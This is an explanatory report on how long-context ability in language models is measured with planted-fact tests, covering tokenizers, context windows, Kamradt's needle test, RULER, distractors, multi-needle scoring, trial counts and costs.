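# Needle-in-a-Haystack and Variable-Tracking Tests of Long-Context Ability in Language Models

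## Why long-context ability is tested with planted facts

A needle-in-a-haystack test checks whether a language model can find one piece of information in a very long input. The tester inserts a fact (the needle) somewhere in a long filler text (the haystack) and asks the model about it at the end. In a variable-tracking test, the tester scatters a series of assignments such as "X2 = X1" through the filler and asks which variables end up with a given value. AI developers often report results on tests like these as evidence that a model can handle long inputs. Judging that evidence requires knowing what developers mean by a long input, and why the amount of text a model accepts is a poor guide to the amount it can use.

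### Tokens, windows and attention

A language model receives text as tokens. A program called a tokenizer splits the text into pieces, each usually a word or part of a word, and replaces each with a number from a fixed vocabulary. A common rule of thumb equates one token with 0.75 English words. Roberts, Han and Albanie (2026), in *How Long Is a Piece of String?*, checked this rule against the tokenizers of ten model families and found it too simple. Claude's and Gemini's tokenizers average well over 0.75 words per token on the 5,000 most frequent English words, while DeepSeek's and Mistral's come closer to 0.6 on the 10,000 most frequent. For words drawn at random from a large English dictionary, the average falls to between 0.35 and 0.45. The word "antidisestablishmentarianism" takes 4 to 9 tokens, depending on the model.

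These differences matter to testers because many tests plant random strings, which different tokenizers split into very different numbers of tokens. *Needle Threading* (Roberts, Han and Albanie, 2024) filled its haystacks with pairs of 32-character random identifiers. One pair took about 50 tokens with GPT-4o's tokenizer and 75 with Gemini 1.5's, so a million Gemini tokens came to only about 700,000 GPT-4o tokens. A description such as "100,000-token haystack" is therefore incomplete unless it names the tokenizer. *NeedleBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a suite of needle tests in English and Chinese, counted every length with GPT-4's tokenizer and left a buffer so that a model whose tokenizer produces more tokens would still receive the whole prompt.

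In this report, the context window is the most tokens a model accepts in one input, though vendors' figures usually include the model's reply as well. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Context windows* defines the window as all the text a model can refer to while generating a response, including the response itself. Any reasoning the model writes before answering also counts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens, which is the sum of a 922,000-token input limit and a 128,000-token output limit. A tester who fills the advertised window with haystack will therefore exceed the input limit.

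The same model can also have different context windows on different services. *You don't need long context* (2026) distinguishes the span a model can handle from the number of tokens a particular service will process in one call, which the operator may set lower. For example, Anthropic gives Claude Opus 4.8 a million tokens on its own service and 200,000 on Microsoft Foundry.

Context windows of about a million tokens are now normal for leading models, including Claude Fable 5.2 (max), as listed by Artificial Analysis in November 2026. *Needle Threading* puts *Moby-Dick* at just over 300,000 tokens, so such a window would hold the novel about three times over.

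Most current language models are transformers, a network design whose central mechanism is attention. For each token, at each layer, the network scores every earlier token for relevance, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and uses those weights to blend in information from the earlier tokens. Every position can thus draw directly on every earlier one, but the model doesn't necessarily use them all well. Mohtashami and Jaggi (2023) point out in *Landmark Attention* that because the weights sum to one, only a limited number of tokens can carry a large weight, however long the text. Weights grow exponentially with scores, so in a simplified case where one needle token competes with *n* − 1 filler tokens that all have the same lower score, the needle's score must be ln(*n* − 1) higher to take half the total weight. That lead is about 6.9 among a thousand tokens and about 13.8 among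 a million. Real networks run many such calculations side by side and in sequence, so this one doesn't predict any particular model's test score, but it shows how a model can miss a needle that it can access directly.

### What the window leaves open

Tests confirm that many models accept more text than they can use reliably. In *Needle Threading*, Roberts and colleagues asked 17 models to return the value paired with a single identifier in haystacks of 1,000 to 630,000 tokens. Most did well at short lengths but lost accuracy before reaching their supported limit, though GPT-4o and Jamba 1.5 Large scored perfectly throughout. In *RULER*, a suite of harder synthetic tasks, Hsieh, Sun and colleagues (2024) found that only half of 17 models with advertised windows of 32,000 tokens or more performed satisfactorily at 32,000.

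Those models are now old. Chroma's *Context Rot* examined 18 newer ones, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 4, and found that they became less reliable as the input grew, even on simple tasks. Chroma sells a search database, which looks more attractive if long inputs work badly, so one might discount its report somewhat. Anthropic has the opposite incentive, but its documentation also warns that accuracy and recall degrade as the token count rises.

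The size of the drop varies with the model and the task. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) tested three sizes of the open-weight model Qwen3 on six-step variable tracking, with 30 trials at each input length. The smallest, Qwen3-8B, had become less accurate by the time inputs reached 16,000 tokens, while the 14B and 32B versions were still correct at 28,000, the longest input tested. Window size alone would not have revealed this difference, because an advertised window is only a limit on input length, and how well a model uses that length has to be measured separately.

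### Why testers write their own facts

Long-context ability can be tested by giving a model a long real document and asking questions about it. Several suites do this, and their tests resemble real tasks, but they are laborious to make. Someone has to read the document, write questions that depend on it, and settle the right answers, and longer documents take more work. Hsieh and colleagues compared six suites that rely wholly or partly on realistic text. Five averaged between about 8,000 and 20,000 tokens, far short of the context windows that models already had in 2024, and none of the six let the tester set the length.

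The lack of control is a bigger problem than the expense. The length of a real report and the position of the relevant passage are already fixed, so if a model misses the answer, the tester cannot easily tell whether the length, the position or the difficulty of the question caused the error. With a planted fact, the tester can keep the question the same and change only the length or the position. In *Needle Threading*, Roberts and colleagues placed the needle at every tenth of the haystack's depth (its position as a percentage of the way through) and repeated this at a range of lengths. At long lengths, most of their models were less accurate when the needle was near the middle. Some researchers had already reported the same pattern, while others had looked for it and not found it. Questions about real documents could hardly settle this disagreement, because moving a clause within a contract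 changes the contract.

A model can also answer some questions from parametric knowledge, meaning what it learned in training rather than what it reads in the input. Asked who commands the *Pequod*, a model will say Ahab whether or not *Moby-Dick* is in its input, so a correct answer is not evidence that it read the text. Li and colleagues deal with this problem by making their needles "abstract and nonexistent in the real world". One needle places a legendary item, the Stardust Shard, on Emerald Island, a location that a model can't work out from general knowledge.

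Hsieh and colleagues found that several models relied more on parametric knowledge as the input grew longer. In a test on a famous book, memory would therefore hide reading failures most often in long inputs, where testers most want to detect them.

Researchers who prefer real text have tried to avoid this by using documents that appeared online after a model's training data ends, or material in languages with almost no written record. The first method stops working as newer models are trained on later data. OpenAI gives April 30, 2026 as the knowledge cutoff of GPT-6 Astra, so questions about documents from early 2026 that were valid for an older model may not be valid for this one. Random numbers drawn afresh for each trial do not go out of date in this way.

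Examples also take little effort to produce, because a short program can write the needle and assemble the haystack. Hsieh and colleagues gave each model 500 examples for every task at every length, which would be impractical for most teams to write by hand. Each example comes with its answer, so marking can be automatic too. *Evaluating Multilingual Long-Context Models for Retrieval and Reasoning* (2024) argues for synthetic tasks partly because testers can easily adapt them to new languages.

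Planted facts make a test less realistic. A lawyer with a case file has to find and combine many relevant facts and provisions, and Li and colleagues doubt that success at extracting one planted sentence shows much about such work. The multilingual study, however, cites some evidence that performance on synthetic retrieval carries over to real data "to a certain extent", though it acknowledges that synthetic tasks alone may not give a full assessment. The two views are compatible. A model that cannot find a planted sentence will probably miss a clause in a real case file too, but finding the sentence does not show that a model can do the rest of the lawyer's work.

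### From associative recall to the passkey

Hsieh and colleagues connect needle tests to associative recall, in which a system receives a cue and must return the item that goes with it, and they trace this work back to John Hopfield's 1982 work on networks that act as memories. In a version that Alex Graves and colleagues used in 2014, a neural network saw a list of items, then one item from the list again, and had to produce the item that came next in the list. Needle tests keep this structure. The needle pairs a key (the label of the fact) with a value (its content), and the question, or query, names the key. The main addition is a great deal of irrelevant text between the needle and the question.

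Mohtashami and Jaggi gave the task the form that language-model researchers adopted. They had extended a model's context window by marking each block of text with a special token, so that attention could select the relevant blocks and skip the rest, and they needed a simple test of whether the model could use information from that far back. Their prompt begins with a notice that important information is hidden in a lot of irrelevant text and that a quiz will follow. The filler is a few short sentences repeated many times, beginning "The grass is green. The sky is blue. The sun is yellow." A passage at a random position in the filler gives a number as the pass key, includes an instruction to remember it, and repeats the number. The prompt ends with a question about the pass key.

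For each trial, the researchers drew the number at random from 1 to 50,000, so a correct guess was very unlikely. They averaged the results of 50 trials at each length, and counted the first whole number in the model's first 100 tokens of output as its answer.

LLaMA 7B, which was trained on inputs of 2,048 tokens, found the key at lengths up to slightly above that but failed completely on longer inputs. The version with the new method still found it with high accuracy at 32,000 tokens.

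Passkey retrieval is good at showing whether a context window works at all, but poor at ranking models whose windows do work. *LLM Maybe LongLM* (2024), which describes another method of extending the window, notes that almost all models can locate the passkey within their effective range, including models not trained to follow instructions. This is probably because the sentence with the number looks nothing like the repeated sentences around it. The paper calls the task easy and far from real use, but defends it as a check on two basic abilities, locating information at any position and then using it. That seems fair, since a failure points to a serious problem and a pass rules out little beyond that problem.

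*KV Cache Compression, But What Must We Give in Return?* (2024) credits the first two widely adopted versions of the test to Mohtashami and Jaggi, who used repeated sentences as filler, and to Greg Kamradt, who in 2023 replaced those sentences with essays by the investor Paul Graham. Later researchers have freely combined parts of the two versions, so the names "passkey" and "needle in a haystack" no longer reliably indicate which filler a test uses. The KV-cache study, for example, hides a seven-digit passkey in the Graham essays.

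### What a tester has to decide

The tester has to choose the filler, the kind of needle, the wording of the question, and the lengths and depths to try, so two tests with the same name may differ in most of the things that affect the score. According to *LLM Maybe LongLM*, the wording of the prompt affects scores on Kamradt's test much more than scores on passkey retrieval.

The tester also has to decide how to score the replies. Mohtashami and Jaggi took the first whole number in the reply, while Hsieh and colleagues check whether the expected answer appears anywhere in it. Suppose the key is 48213 and a model replies, "I found 1 pass key: 48213." The model found the needle, but it fails under the first rule, which reads its answer as 1, and passes under the second. In *Needle Threading*, Roberts and colleagues had another model rewrite the replies in a fixed format before comparing them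 with the right answers. This avoids this kind of error but makes the score depend partly on the second model.

A score on a planted-fact test supports only limited conclusions. *Inference for Reasoning Models* argues that a model has no useful operating length until the tester has named a task, a scoring method and a threshold for acceptable performance. Even then, a tester who tries only a few lengths can conclude only that the model crossed the threshold somewhere between two of them. A carefully measured length still describes performance on planted facts in filler, so the tester needs other evidence to judge how far it holds for contracts, code or case files.

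## Running a single-needle test

Most single-needle tests are based on one that Greg Kamradt ran on two models in November 2023. The code is public in the repository *Needle In A Haystack* (2023). Several choices in running the test affect the score, and some of Kamradt's choices suit current models poorly.

### Kamradt's procedure and results

Kamradt used Paul Graham's essays as filler. The needle was a statement that the best thing to do in San Francisco is to eat a sandwich and sit in Dolores Park on a sunny day. For each test, the program inserted the needle at a set depth, sent the whole text to the model and asked what to do in San Francisco. A separate instance of GPT-4 then scored the reply. The program repeated this for every combination of text length and needle depth, and Kamradt displayed the scores as a heatmap, a table with one cell per combination, coloured by score.

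Kamradt's slides, *LLM Context Length Testing*, give the size of both grids. Kamradt tested GPT-4 Turbo, which accepted 128,000 tokens, at 15 lengths from 1,000 tokens to the maximum and at 15 depths, with two runs per cell at the larger lengths. Of the 225 cells, 27 scored below 100%. Seven of those scored 0%, and the other 20 ranged from 40% to 85%. One or two runs marked simply right or wrong could only produce 0%, 50% or 100%, so the grader must have given partial credit.

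In the slides, recall is weak at depths of 10% to 50% in long inputs. The Decoder's news report on the test, *GPT-4 Turbo's best new feature doesn't work very well*, also reports that recall fell above 73,000 tokens and that GPT-4 always found a needle placed at the very start.

Claude 2.1 had a larger window, and Kamradt tested it on a larger grid of 35 lengths and 35 depths, up to 200,000 tokens. According to The Decoder's follow-up, *Anthropic's best Claude 2.1 feature suffers the same fate as GPT-4 Turbo*, the model was almost perfect at the very top and bottom of the text, first missed needles at about 24,000 tokens, and deteriorated sharply above about 90,000. In the Claude 2.1 model card, Anthropic acknowledged that its first version of the 200,000-token window sometimes missed information midway through a text, but said the update had improved this. Claude 2.1's score also depended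 heavily on the wording of the prompt, so Arize tried two prompts for Claude when it reran the experiment in *The Needle In a Haystack Test*.

These results attracted a lot of attention, but they rested on very few calls per cell, and The Decoder noted at the time that they were not statistically significant. One or two trials in a cell are too few to estimate how often GPT-4 Turbo would fail at that length and depth.

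### Filler and needle

The content of the filler can affect scores, not just its length. Chroma placed needles on two topics in two kinds of filler, Graham's essays and scientific papers. In the essays, models found needles about scientific search tools significantly more often than needles about writing advice, a common theme of the essays. In the papers, the needle's topic made little difference. Chroma cautions that two topics are too few to establish a general rule. Shuffling the filler's sentences also changed the scores, although the vocabulary and topic stayed the same.

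The sandwich sentence stands out among essays that are mostly about other things, so a model can probably find it more easily than one clause among similar clauses. It may even stand out too much. *SAGE Celer 2.6 Technical Card* (2026) reports that, at the longest lengths, the strongest Celer model's answers often included both the needle and a remark that the sentence might not belong in the text.

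The filler must not contain another answer to the question. Chroma checked this by searching its filler for the ten passages most similar to the question and reading them. McKinnon (2025), in *Retrieval Quality at Context Limit*, checked more directly by asking the questions with the needles removed. The filler was the script of the television series *Friends*, and the needles were invented dialogue, such as Monica naming honey lavender as her favourite ice cream. Without that dialogue, the model answered that the series never specified a flavour. This check also catches answers from parametric knowledge. The original needle is prone to these because Dolores Park is a real place and a reasonable guess.

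Ebrahimzadeh and Salili chose fiction for the same reason in *Not All Needles Are Found* (2026). They planted new facts about the characters in Balzac's *La Comédie Humaine*, which runs to about two million tokens of consistent prose. To produce shorter haystacks, they had a program summarise sections of the text to the required length. Their short haystacks therefore differ from their long ones in style and density as well as length, so it is harder to attribute a drop in score to length alone. McKinnon avoided this problem by cutting off the end of the script instead.

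The question also has to fit the needle. Kamradt's needle and question share most of their words, which makes the needle easier to find. Some later versions give the model more help. *Forgetting Transformer* (2025) ends its prompt with the opening words of the answer, so the model only has to complete the sentence. In an "easy mode", the needle also includes the question, so scores from that mode are not comparable with those from Kamradt's test.

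### The grader

Kamradt's package still marks replies with a language model, by default a version of GPT-3.5 from early 2024, which a tester today would want to replace. A model can recognise a correct answer in different words, but it can make mistakes, and it may be marking its own answers. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili used GPT-5 mini to grade four models, including GPT-5 mini itself. McKinnon also had Gemini 2.5 Flash grade its own answers, but then checked them by hand, which is practical for a couple of hundred short replies.

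Rule-based scoring avoids this conflict but can penalise trivial differences. *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval* (2025) gives points for each keyword of the needle that appears in the output, and five points for the exact sentence. The sandwich sentence contains a slight grammatical flaw, and a model that corrects it gets four. That rule is reasonable for studying exact copying, but it understates how often a model finds the fact.

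Testers should also record refusals separately from wrong answers, because marking only right and wrong hides how often a model declined to answer. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili ran every test twice, once with an added instruction to say so if the answer was not in the text. At its maximum input length, GPT-5 mini answered 89% of the direct questions correctly without the instruction and 72% with it. The text contained the answers both times, so the lower figure partly reflects the model's readiness to refuse.

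### Lengths

Kamradt spaced the lengths evenly, at 1,000 tokens, 10,000, 19,000 and so on. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili used steps of 10% of each model's window. Their method shows how each model performs near its own limit, but it can mislead readers comparing models. At full length, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2 both answered 99% of direct questions correctly, but Gemini's input was a million tokens long and DeepSeek's was 128,000. Results should therefore give lengths in tokens as well as percentages.

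An average over all lengths can hide a decline at the longest ones. GPT-5 mini scored 96.4% over the whole grid but 89% at its maximum of 272,000 tokens, and its scores began to fall sharply above 100,000 tokens.

To find the real limit, McKinnon lengthened the input in steps until the service rejected it. The rejected prompt contained 1,105,498 tokens, over the limit of 1,048,576, and the longest successful prompt filled 92% of the window. Kamradt's package subtracts a fixed 200 tokens from each input to leave room for the system message and the reply. A model that reasons at length before answering needs far more room, so a tester working near the limit has to increase that number.

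### Depths and position effects

Kamradt varied the depth because of a study from earlier that year. In *Lost in the Middle*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) gave models 10, 20 or 30 short Wikipedia passages and a question that only one passage answered, then moved that passage through the order. Accuracy followed a U-shaped curve, highest when the passage came first or last and lowest when it was in the middle. GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy fell by more than 20% at worst. With 20 or 30 passages, its lowest accuracy was below the 56.1% it scored from memory with no passages.

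To test whether models had trouble with the search itself, Liu and colleagues replaced the passages with up to 300 pairs of random identifiers and asked for the partner of a given identifier, with 500 examples per setting. Claude 1.3 was nearly perfect, while several other models again did worst when the requested pair was in the middle. Stating the request both before and after the pairs brought performance close to perfect but helped little on the Wikipedia questions. A tester therefore has to keep the question in the same place while moving the needle.

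Later studies found that the shape of the curve depends on input length and the model. *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits* (2025) reports that the U shape fades once the input fills more than half of the window. Near the limit, accuracy improves as the relevant text gets closer to the end. *HELMET* (2024) tested six depths at lengths up to 128,000 tokens and also found the best results near the end, with the middle often ahead of the start on long inputs. *Robustness and Reasoning Fidelity of Large Language Models* (2026) hid relevant code among unrelated code and found that most models did best when the relevant code came last. Llama 3.1 405B scored only 40% when the relevant COBOL code came at the start of a 128,000-token input. In Kamradt's test, by contrast, GPT-4 Turbo was most reliable when the needle was at the start.

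Many newer models show no position effect when the needle is a single easy fact. Chroma tried 11 positions across its 18 models and saw no notable variation on the plain needle task. McKinnon asked Gemini 2.5 Flash 26 questions about needles spread from the beginning to the end of the script, and it answered all of them correctly at each of seven lengths. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili also found Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2 nearly perfect at every depth. Of the other two models they tested, GPT-5 mini dropped to about 80% at the halfway point, and Claude Haiku 4.5 still did worse in the middle than at either end, most visibly on questions that required an inference from the planted facts.

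A flat line at 100% may also mean that the scoring is too coarse to show a difference. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training*, tracked a Tencent model during additional training on long texts, using the sandwich needle. Besides the usual score, they measured perplexity, which is low when a model assigns high probability to the words of the correct answer. The usual score stayed at 100% after 50 billion tokens of training, but perplexity kept falling until 150 billion. For inputs of 16,000 to 64,000 tokens, perplexity was especially high when the needle was at 30% to 80% depth.

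Position effects can reappear on harder tasks. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (*Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, 2026) placed a school mathematics problem either at the end or in the middle of a long text. At 64,000 tokens, with other solved problems as filler, MiMo-v2-Flash's accuracy fell from 96% with the problem at the end to 8% with it in the middle. Three of the four newer models they tested stayed within 6 points with this filler, but all four dropped by 16 to 56 points when the filler problems were unanswered. The researchers moved the task itself among competing tasks, so their result does not show that the models would miss a planted fact. It does mean that a flat needle heatmap is weak evidence that position no longer matters for a model.

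Some testers leave out the two ends of the text. *SATFormer* (Gunasekaran, Wright and colleagues, 2026) averaged over depths of 25%, 50% and 75% because the small models trained for the paper mostly failed at 0%, and recency dominated the results at 100%. A needle at 100% depth sits right before the question, so finding it is almost no evidence that a model can handle long inputs. The reason for excluding 0% applies less generally, since the start was hard for these models but easy for GPT-4 Turbo. Kamradt's package now accepts only depths above 0 and below 100, whereas LOOM-Scope's *NIAH*, another testing tool, allows both ends. If testers include the ends, it is better to report those results separately.

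The spacing of the depths has a similar effect on averages. For Claude 2.1, Kamradt used a sigmoid spacing, which puts the points close together near the ends of the text and spreads them out in the middle. Of the 35 depths, 20 lie in the first or last tenth of the text, so a plain average gives more weight to the ends, where Claude 2.1 did best, than to the remaining 80%.

Rizwan, Abdus Salam and Uddin (2026), in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, propose measuring unevenness by subtracting average recall in the first quarter of the text from average recall in the last quarter. For a planned test of a large model, they decided in advance to count a gap within 5 points as even reading, a gap beyond 15 as uneven, and anything between as inconclusive. Their measure ignores the middle half of the text, so a tester looking for a U-shaped recall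 curve still needs to compare the best and worst positions, as Liu and colleagues recommend.

### Trials and cost

Suppose a test uses context lengths of 32,000, 128,000, 256,000 and 512,000 tokens, five needle depths, and 20 trials at each combination of length and depth. That makes 400 calls, 100 at each length. The input totals 92.8 million tokens, which costs $928 at $10 per million. The longest length accounts for $512 of this and the shortest for $32.

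If the model makes no mistakes in a cell, the tester still can't conclude that it never fails there. With a true failure rate of *f*, the chance of 20 successes in a row is (1 − *f*)^20, which falls to 5% when *f* is about 14%. The cell therefore rules out failure rates above 14% with 95% confidence, but not lower ones. The same calculation for other numbers of trials shows what the money buys:

| Trials per cell | Calls | Cost at $10 per million tokens | Failure rate still possible after no failures in a cell |
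|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | $46 | 95% |
| 2 | 40 | $93 | 78% |
| 20 | 400 | $928 | 14% |
| 100 | 2,000 | $4,640 | 3% |

A perfect cell in Kamradt's GPT-4 heatmap corresponds to one of the top two rows, so a model that fails most of the time could still produce it.

Pooling the five depths gives 100 trials at each length. If the model passes all of them, its failure rate averaged over depths is at most about 3%. A model that failed 14% of the time at one depth and never at the others would average 2.8%, so the pooled result would not rule out this pattern.

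When a model sometimes fails, estimating the failure rate takes more trials. Rizwan and colleagues calculate that, in the worst case of a true score near 50%, a margin of 10 points either way requires 97 trials per depth, and a margin of 5 points requires 385. At a million tokens and 11 depths, the 10-point margin would require the model to read 1.07 billion tokens, which would cost about $10,700 at the price above. They recommend calculating the margin with Wilson intervals, which remain reliable for scores near 0% or 100%, unlike the usual formula. For 20 successes out of 20, the two-sided Wilson interval includes failure rates up to 16%, slightly more than the one-sided 14% in the table.

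Few published tests come near these numbers. The developer of Celer 2.6 used 15 depths and three runs at each length. If each run was a single needle, that is 45 trials per length, too few to confidently rank two of its models that scored 94% and 88% at the maximum length. Zhang and colleagues used 50 trials per condition, and a fall from 98% to 74% was not statistically significant after they corrected for 27 comparisons. *Memory as a cache* (2026), a study of a new model design, used 1,024 trials per cell, which gives a margin of error of about 3 points.

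The trials also have to differ from one another. Sending an identical prompt 20 times with temperature (the setting that controls randomness) at zero mostly repeats the same measurement. Drawing new filler and a new needle for each trial costs nothing extra. McKinnon saved money by putting all 26 questions into one prompt, so seven calls produced 182 answers. But the 26 answers at each length came from one call on one text, so they are weaker evidence than answers from 26 separate calls would be.

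Actual bills may be higher than in the example. Willison (2026) noted in March that Google charged more for Gemini 3.1 Pro prompts above 200,000 tokens and OpenAI for GPT-5.4 prompts above 272,000, while Anthropic charged the same rate up to a million. Under Google's rule, the surcharge would apply to 83% of the tokens in the example. Kamradt's Claude 2.1 run cost about $1,000, which Anthropic helped cover with credits, according to *Anthropic Claude 2.1 LLM Turbocharges Performance, Offers Beta Tool Use*. The run covered 1,225 cells, most of them probably with a single trial. For open-weight models, the cost is mainly machine time. LOOM-Scope lists about two hours for its version of the test on four A100 graphics processors.

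A tester with less money can begin with five trials per cell, which costs $232 in the example, and spend the rest of the budget on the cells where failures appear. The tester should score the follow-up trials separately, because a cell chosen for its failures will tend to look worse in the first batch than it really is, and including that batch would bias the final score.

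## Adding distractors and more needles

If every model finds a single needle, testers can make the test harder without making it longer. They can add distractors, which are statements that resemble the needle but are not the answer, or they can add several needles and ask for more than one of them. These changes affect the score very differently, so a "multi-needle" result means little unless the developer says what the model had to ignore and what it had to return.

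### RULER's four kinds of retrieval task

The needles in RULER follow this pattern: "One of the special magic numbers for {word} is: {number}." The word is the key and the number is the value. Hsieh and colleagues chose this pattern over Kamradt's sandwich sentence because a program can easily generate thousands of such needles by drawing new words and numbers.

The prompt begins with the same kind of notice as the passkey test. The question comes at the end, followed by the opening words of the answer ("The special magic number for ... mentioned in the provided text is") for the model to complete. Hsieh and colleagues added these words to stop models from refusing or explaining themselves. Models will probably score lower on a test that lets them answer freely.

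The suite has four families of retrieval tasks. Developers' reports often use the abbreviations in the table. NIAH stands for "needle in a haystack".

| Family | Planted needles (key → value) | Question asks for | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One needle (S-NIAH) | harbor → 4821730 | the number for harbor | 4821730 |
| Several keys, one requested (MK-NIAH) | harbor → 4821730, violin → 9150264 | the number for harbor | 4821730 |
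| Several values under one key (MV-NIAH) | harbor → 4821730, harbor → 9150264 | all the numbers for harbor | 4821730 and 9150264 |
| Several keys, all requested (MQ-NIAH) | harbor → 4821730, violin → 9150264 | the numbers for harbor and violin | 4821730 and 9150264 |

The standard version of the suite has 13 tasks, eight of which test retrieval. Three use a single needle, which is a number in repeated sentences, a number in Graham's essays, or a 32-digit identifier in the essays. Another three include several keys but ask about only one, with either three distractors in the essays or a haystack made entirely of distractors. The last two plant four needles and ask for all four values, which share one key in one task and have separate keys in the other. Hsieh and colleagues started with 18 configurations across the whole suite, tested them on eight open-weight models, and dropped several whose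 results closely tracked those of another task.

Some models that did well with a single needle did worse on the harder tasks. At 128,000 tokens, a GPT-4 preview from November 2023 scored 100% on both single-number tasks but averaged 84.8% over all eight retrieval tasks, so it must have averaged about 80% on the other six. By the same calculation, Llama 3.1 70B averaged about 72% on those six, compared with 98% and almost 100% on the two single-number tasks. Gemini 1.5 Pro averaged 99.6% over all eight.

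RULER reports one figure for each input length and does not break it down by needle depth. A tester who wants to know whether distractors do more harm in the middle of the text has to record the positions separately.

### A haystack made of distractors

In ordinary filler, a model can find the needle without using the key, because only one sentence mentions a magic number. With three distractors, four sentences mention one, so the model has to use the key to choose the right sentence.

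In the hardest setting, Hsieh and colleagues build the entire haystack from needle sentences instead of essays. Each sentence has its own key and value, and only one key matches the question. At 15 to 20 tokens per sentence, a 128,000-token haystack would hold roughly 6,400 to 8,500 of them. One version uses words as keys and numbers as values, and the other uses 32-digit identifiers for both, as in the test from Liu and colleagues' *Lost in the Middle*.

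Each key in such a haystack has to be unique, because a second needle with the same key would give the question two correct answers. The values should also differ, or a model that picks the wrong needle could still pass.

Hsieh and colleagues studied the effect of distractors most closely on Yi-34B, an open-weight model from 2023 with an advertised window of 200,000 tokens. Yi was almost perfect on the single word-and-number needle. Its score fell steadily as they added distractors, and at 256,000 tokens it lost about 40 points when distractors filled the whole haystack. That length is beyond Yi's advertised window, so the size of the loss is weak evidence of how a model behaves within its limits.

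When the haystack was full of distractors, Yi often returned the value of a needle close to the right one. It had apparently located the right region of the text but could not pick out the key. Testers can check for this in other models by recording which distractor each wrong value came from and how far it was from the target. Wrong values from all over the text would suggest that the model had not even roughly located the needle.

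Results also depend on the form of the value. Yi did worst on 32-digit identifiers among the kinds of needle that Hsieh and colleagues tried, and on inputs longer than 128,000 tokens it sometimes returned only part of one. A scorer that looks for the whole identifier counts this as a miss, although the model may have found the right needle and failed to copy it in full. Testers who use long identifiers should count incomplete answers separately from wrong ones.

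### Asking for several answers at once

Yi's score dropped by about 15 points when Hsieh and colleagues increased the number of requested keys from one to eight. When several values shared a key, Yi often repeated some of them and left out others.

LangChain, a company that makes tools for building applications on language models, found a similar problem in GPT-4. Many of these applications fetch documents for a model to read, and one question may require several facts from them. LangChain therefore extended Kamradt's code to plant one, three or ten sentences, each naming a secret ingredient of the perfect pizza. It spaced the needles roughly evenly and tested inputs from 1,000 to 120,000 tokens. GPT-4 found a smaller share of the ingredients as their number or the input length grew.

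In one run with ten ingredients hidden as needles in 24,800 tokens, GPT-4 named only the last four in the text (pear slices, espresso-soaked dates, gorgonzola dolce and candied walnuts). With ten needles, GPT-4 began to miss those near the start at around 25,000 tokens, compared with about 73,000 in Kamradt's single-needle test.

LangChain also asked for the first letter of each ingredient, which adds a trivial step after finding the ingredients. Scores were lower than when the model only had to list them.

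The test had only three runs per setting. The question also did not ask for *all* the ingredients or say how many there were, so a model could reasonably have stopped at four. RULER's question does ask for all the values. A tester repeating the experiment should shuffle the ingredients between runs. If figs always come first, a model that tends to overlook figs will seem to have trouble with the start of the text.

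The scoring rule can matter as much as the number of needles. Suppose a model finds each of eight needles 95% of the time, independently of the others. Its average score is 95% if each needle earns an eighth of a point, but about 66% (0.95^8) if it gets credit only for finding all eight. To find all eight 95% of the time, it would have to find each needle about 99.4% of the time.

Published tests differ on whether they give partial credit. Hsieh and colleagues give credit for each expected value that appears in the reply. *One ruler to measure them all* (Kim, Russell and colleagues, 2025) adapts RULER to 26 languages and, when the task requests several keys, counts a reply as correct only if it is complete. On a test with four requested keys, the model in the example would score 95% with partial credit and 81% under the stricter rule.

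Independence is only a convenient assumption. In the LangChain run, all six missing ingredients came from the first part of the text, so the misses were not scattered at random. If a model finds 95% of eight needles on average, it could find all eight in anywhere from 60% to 95% of its replies. The rate is 60% if no reply misses more than one needle, and 95% if every reply finds either all eight or none.

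A tester can't tell from the average alone where in that range a model falls. The tester should store the result for each needle and report both figures, because someone collecting every termination clause in a set of contracts needs complete replies, while someone looking for a few examples can tolerate omissions.

### Following several threads

In *Needle Threading*, Roberts and colleagues asked models for up to 25 values at once from their haystacks of random identifier pairs. They found that input length affected accuracy far more than the number of needles, which made little difference to the stronger models. Whether the requested pairs were adjacent or scattered also made little difference.

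The apparent conflict with LangChain's result may arise because Roberts and colleagues gave the model the exact keys to look up, whereas LangChain gave it a description and the model had to find everything that fitted. Another experiment by Roberts and colleagues supports this explanation. They put a special character, such as an asterisk, in some of the keys and asked for the values of all keys containing it. When these keys were scattered through the text, accuracy fell noticeably as their number grew, but it was higher when they were close together.

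They also linked pairs into threads, so that the value in one pair was the key of the next. The model received the first key and had to return the value at the end of a thread of 2 to 25 steps. This resembles variable tracking, except that the model returns only the final value, not every name along the way. Accuracy fell as the threads or the input grew longer. Almost all models did much better when each step led forward in the text than when it led backward, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet the exception.

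The most surprising finding was that following several threads together lowered the models' scores only slightly. Roberts and colleagues call such models "thread-safe", a programming term for code that can safely run several tasks at once. In haystacks of 20,000 tokens with three-step threads, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did as well with 25 threads as with a few, while GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro declined gradually. The evidence is weaker for long haystacks because many models scored close to zero on a single thread, so extra threads could hardly lower their scores.

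To compare the tasks, the researchers estimated effective length, the longest input at which a model still scored above a threshold, which they set at 75%. They measured it in characters because the models' tokenizers differ so much on identifiers. The figures below are in thousands of characters:

| Model | Advertised window | Ten named keys | Ten keys marked with a character | One five-step thread |
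|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2,472 | 430 | 220 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 309 | 309 | 121 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 214 | 214 | 14 | 7 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 214 | 124 | 60 | 0 |

GPT-4o could look up ten named keys across its whole window, but could reliably find ten marked keys only in a text about a fifteenth as long. All four models failed to follow a five-step thread at almost any length. Newer models have replaced all four, so the table is a better guide to how hard the tasks are than to what current models can do.

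### MRCR: the nth identical request

A haystack of identifiers doesn't resemble anything a user would send. MRCR (multi-round co-reference resolution) instead hides its needles in a long chat. In *HELM Long Context*, a comparison of ten recent models, Mai and Attia (2025) trace the test to two Google publications from 2024, the Gemini 1.5 technical report and a benchmark called Michelangelo. OpenAI released a public version in April 2025 and describes it in *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API*.

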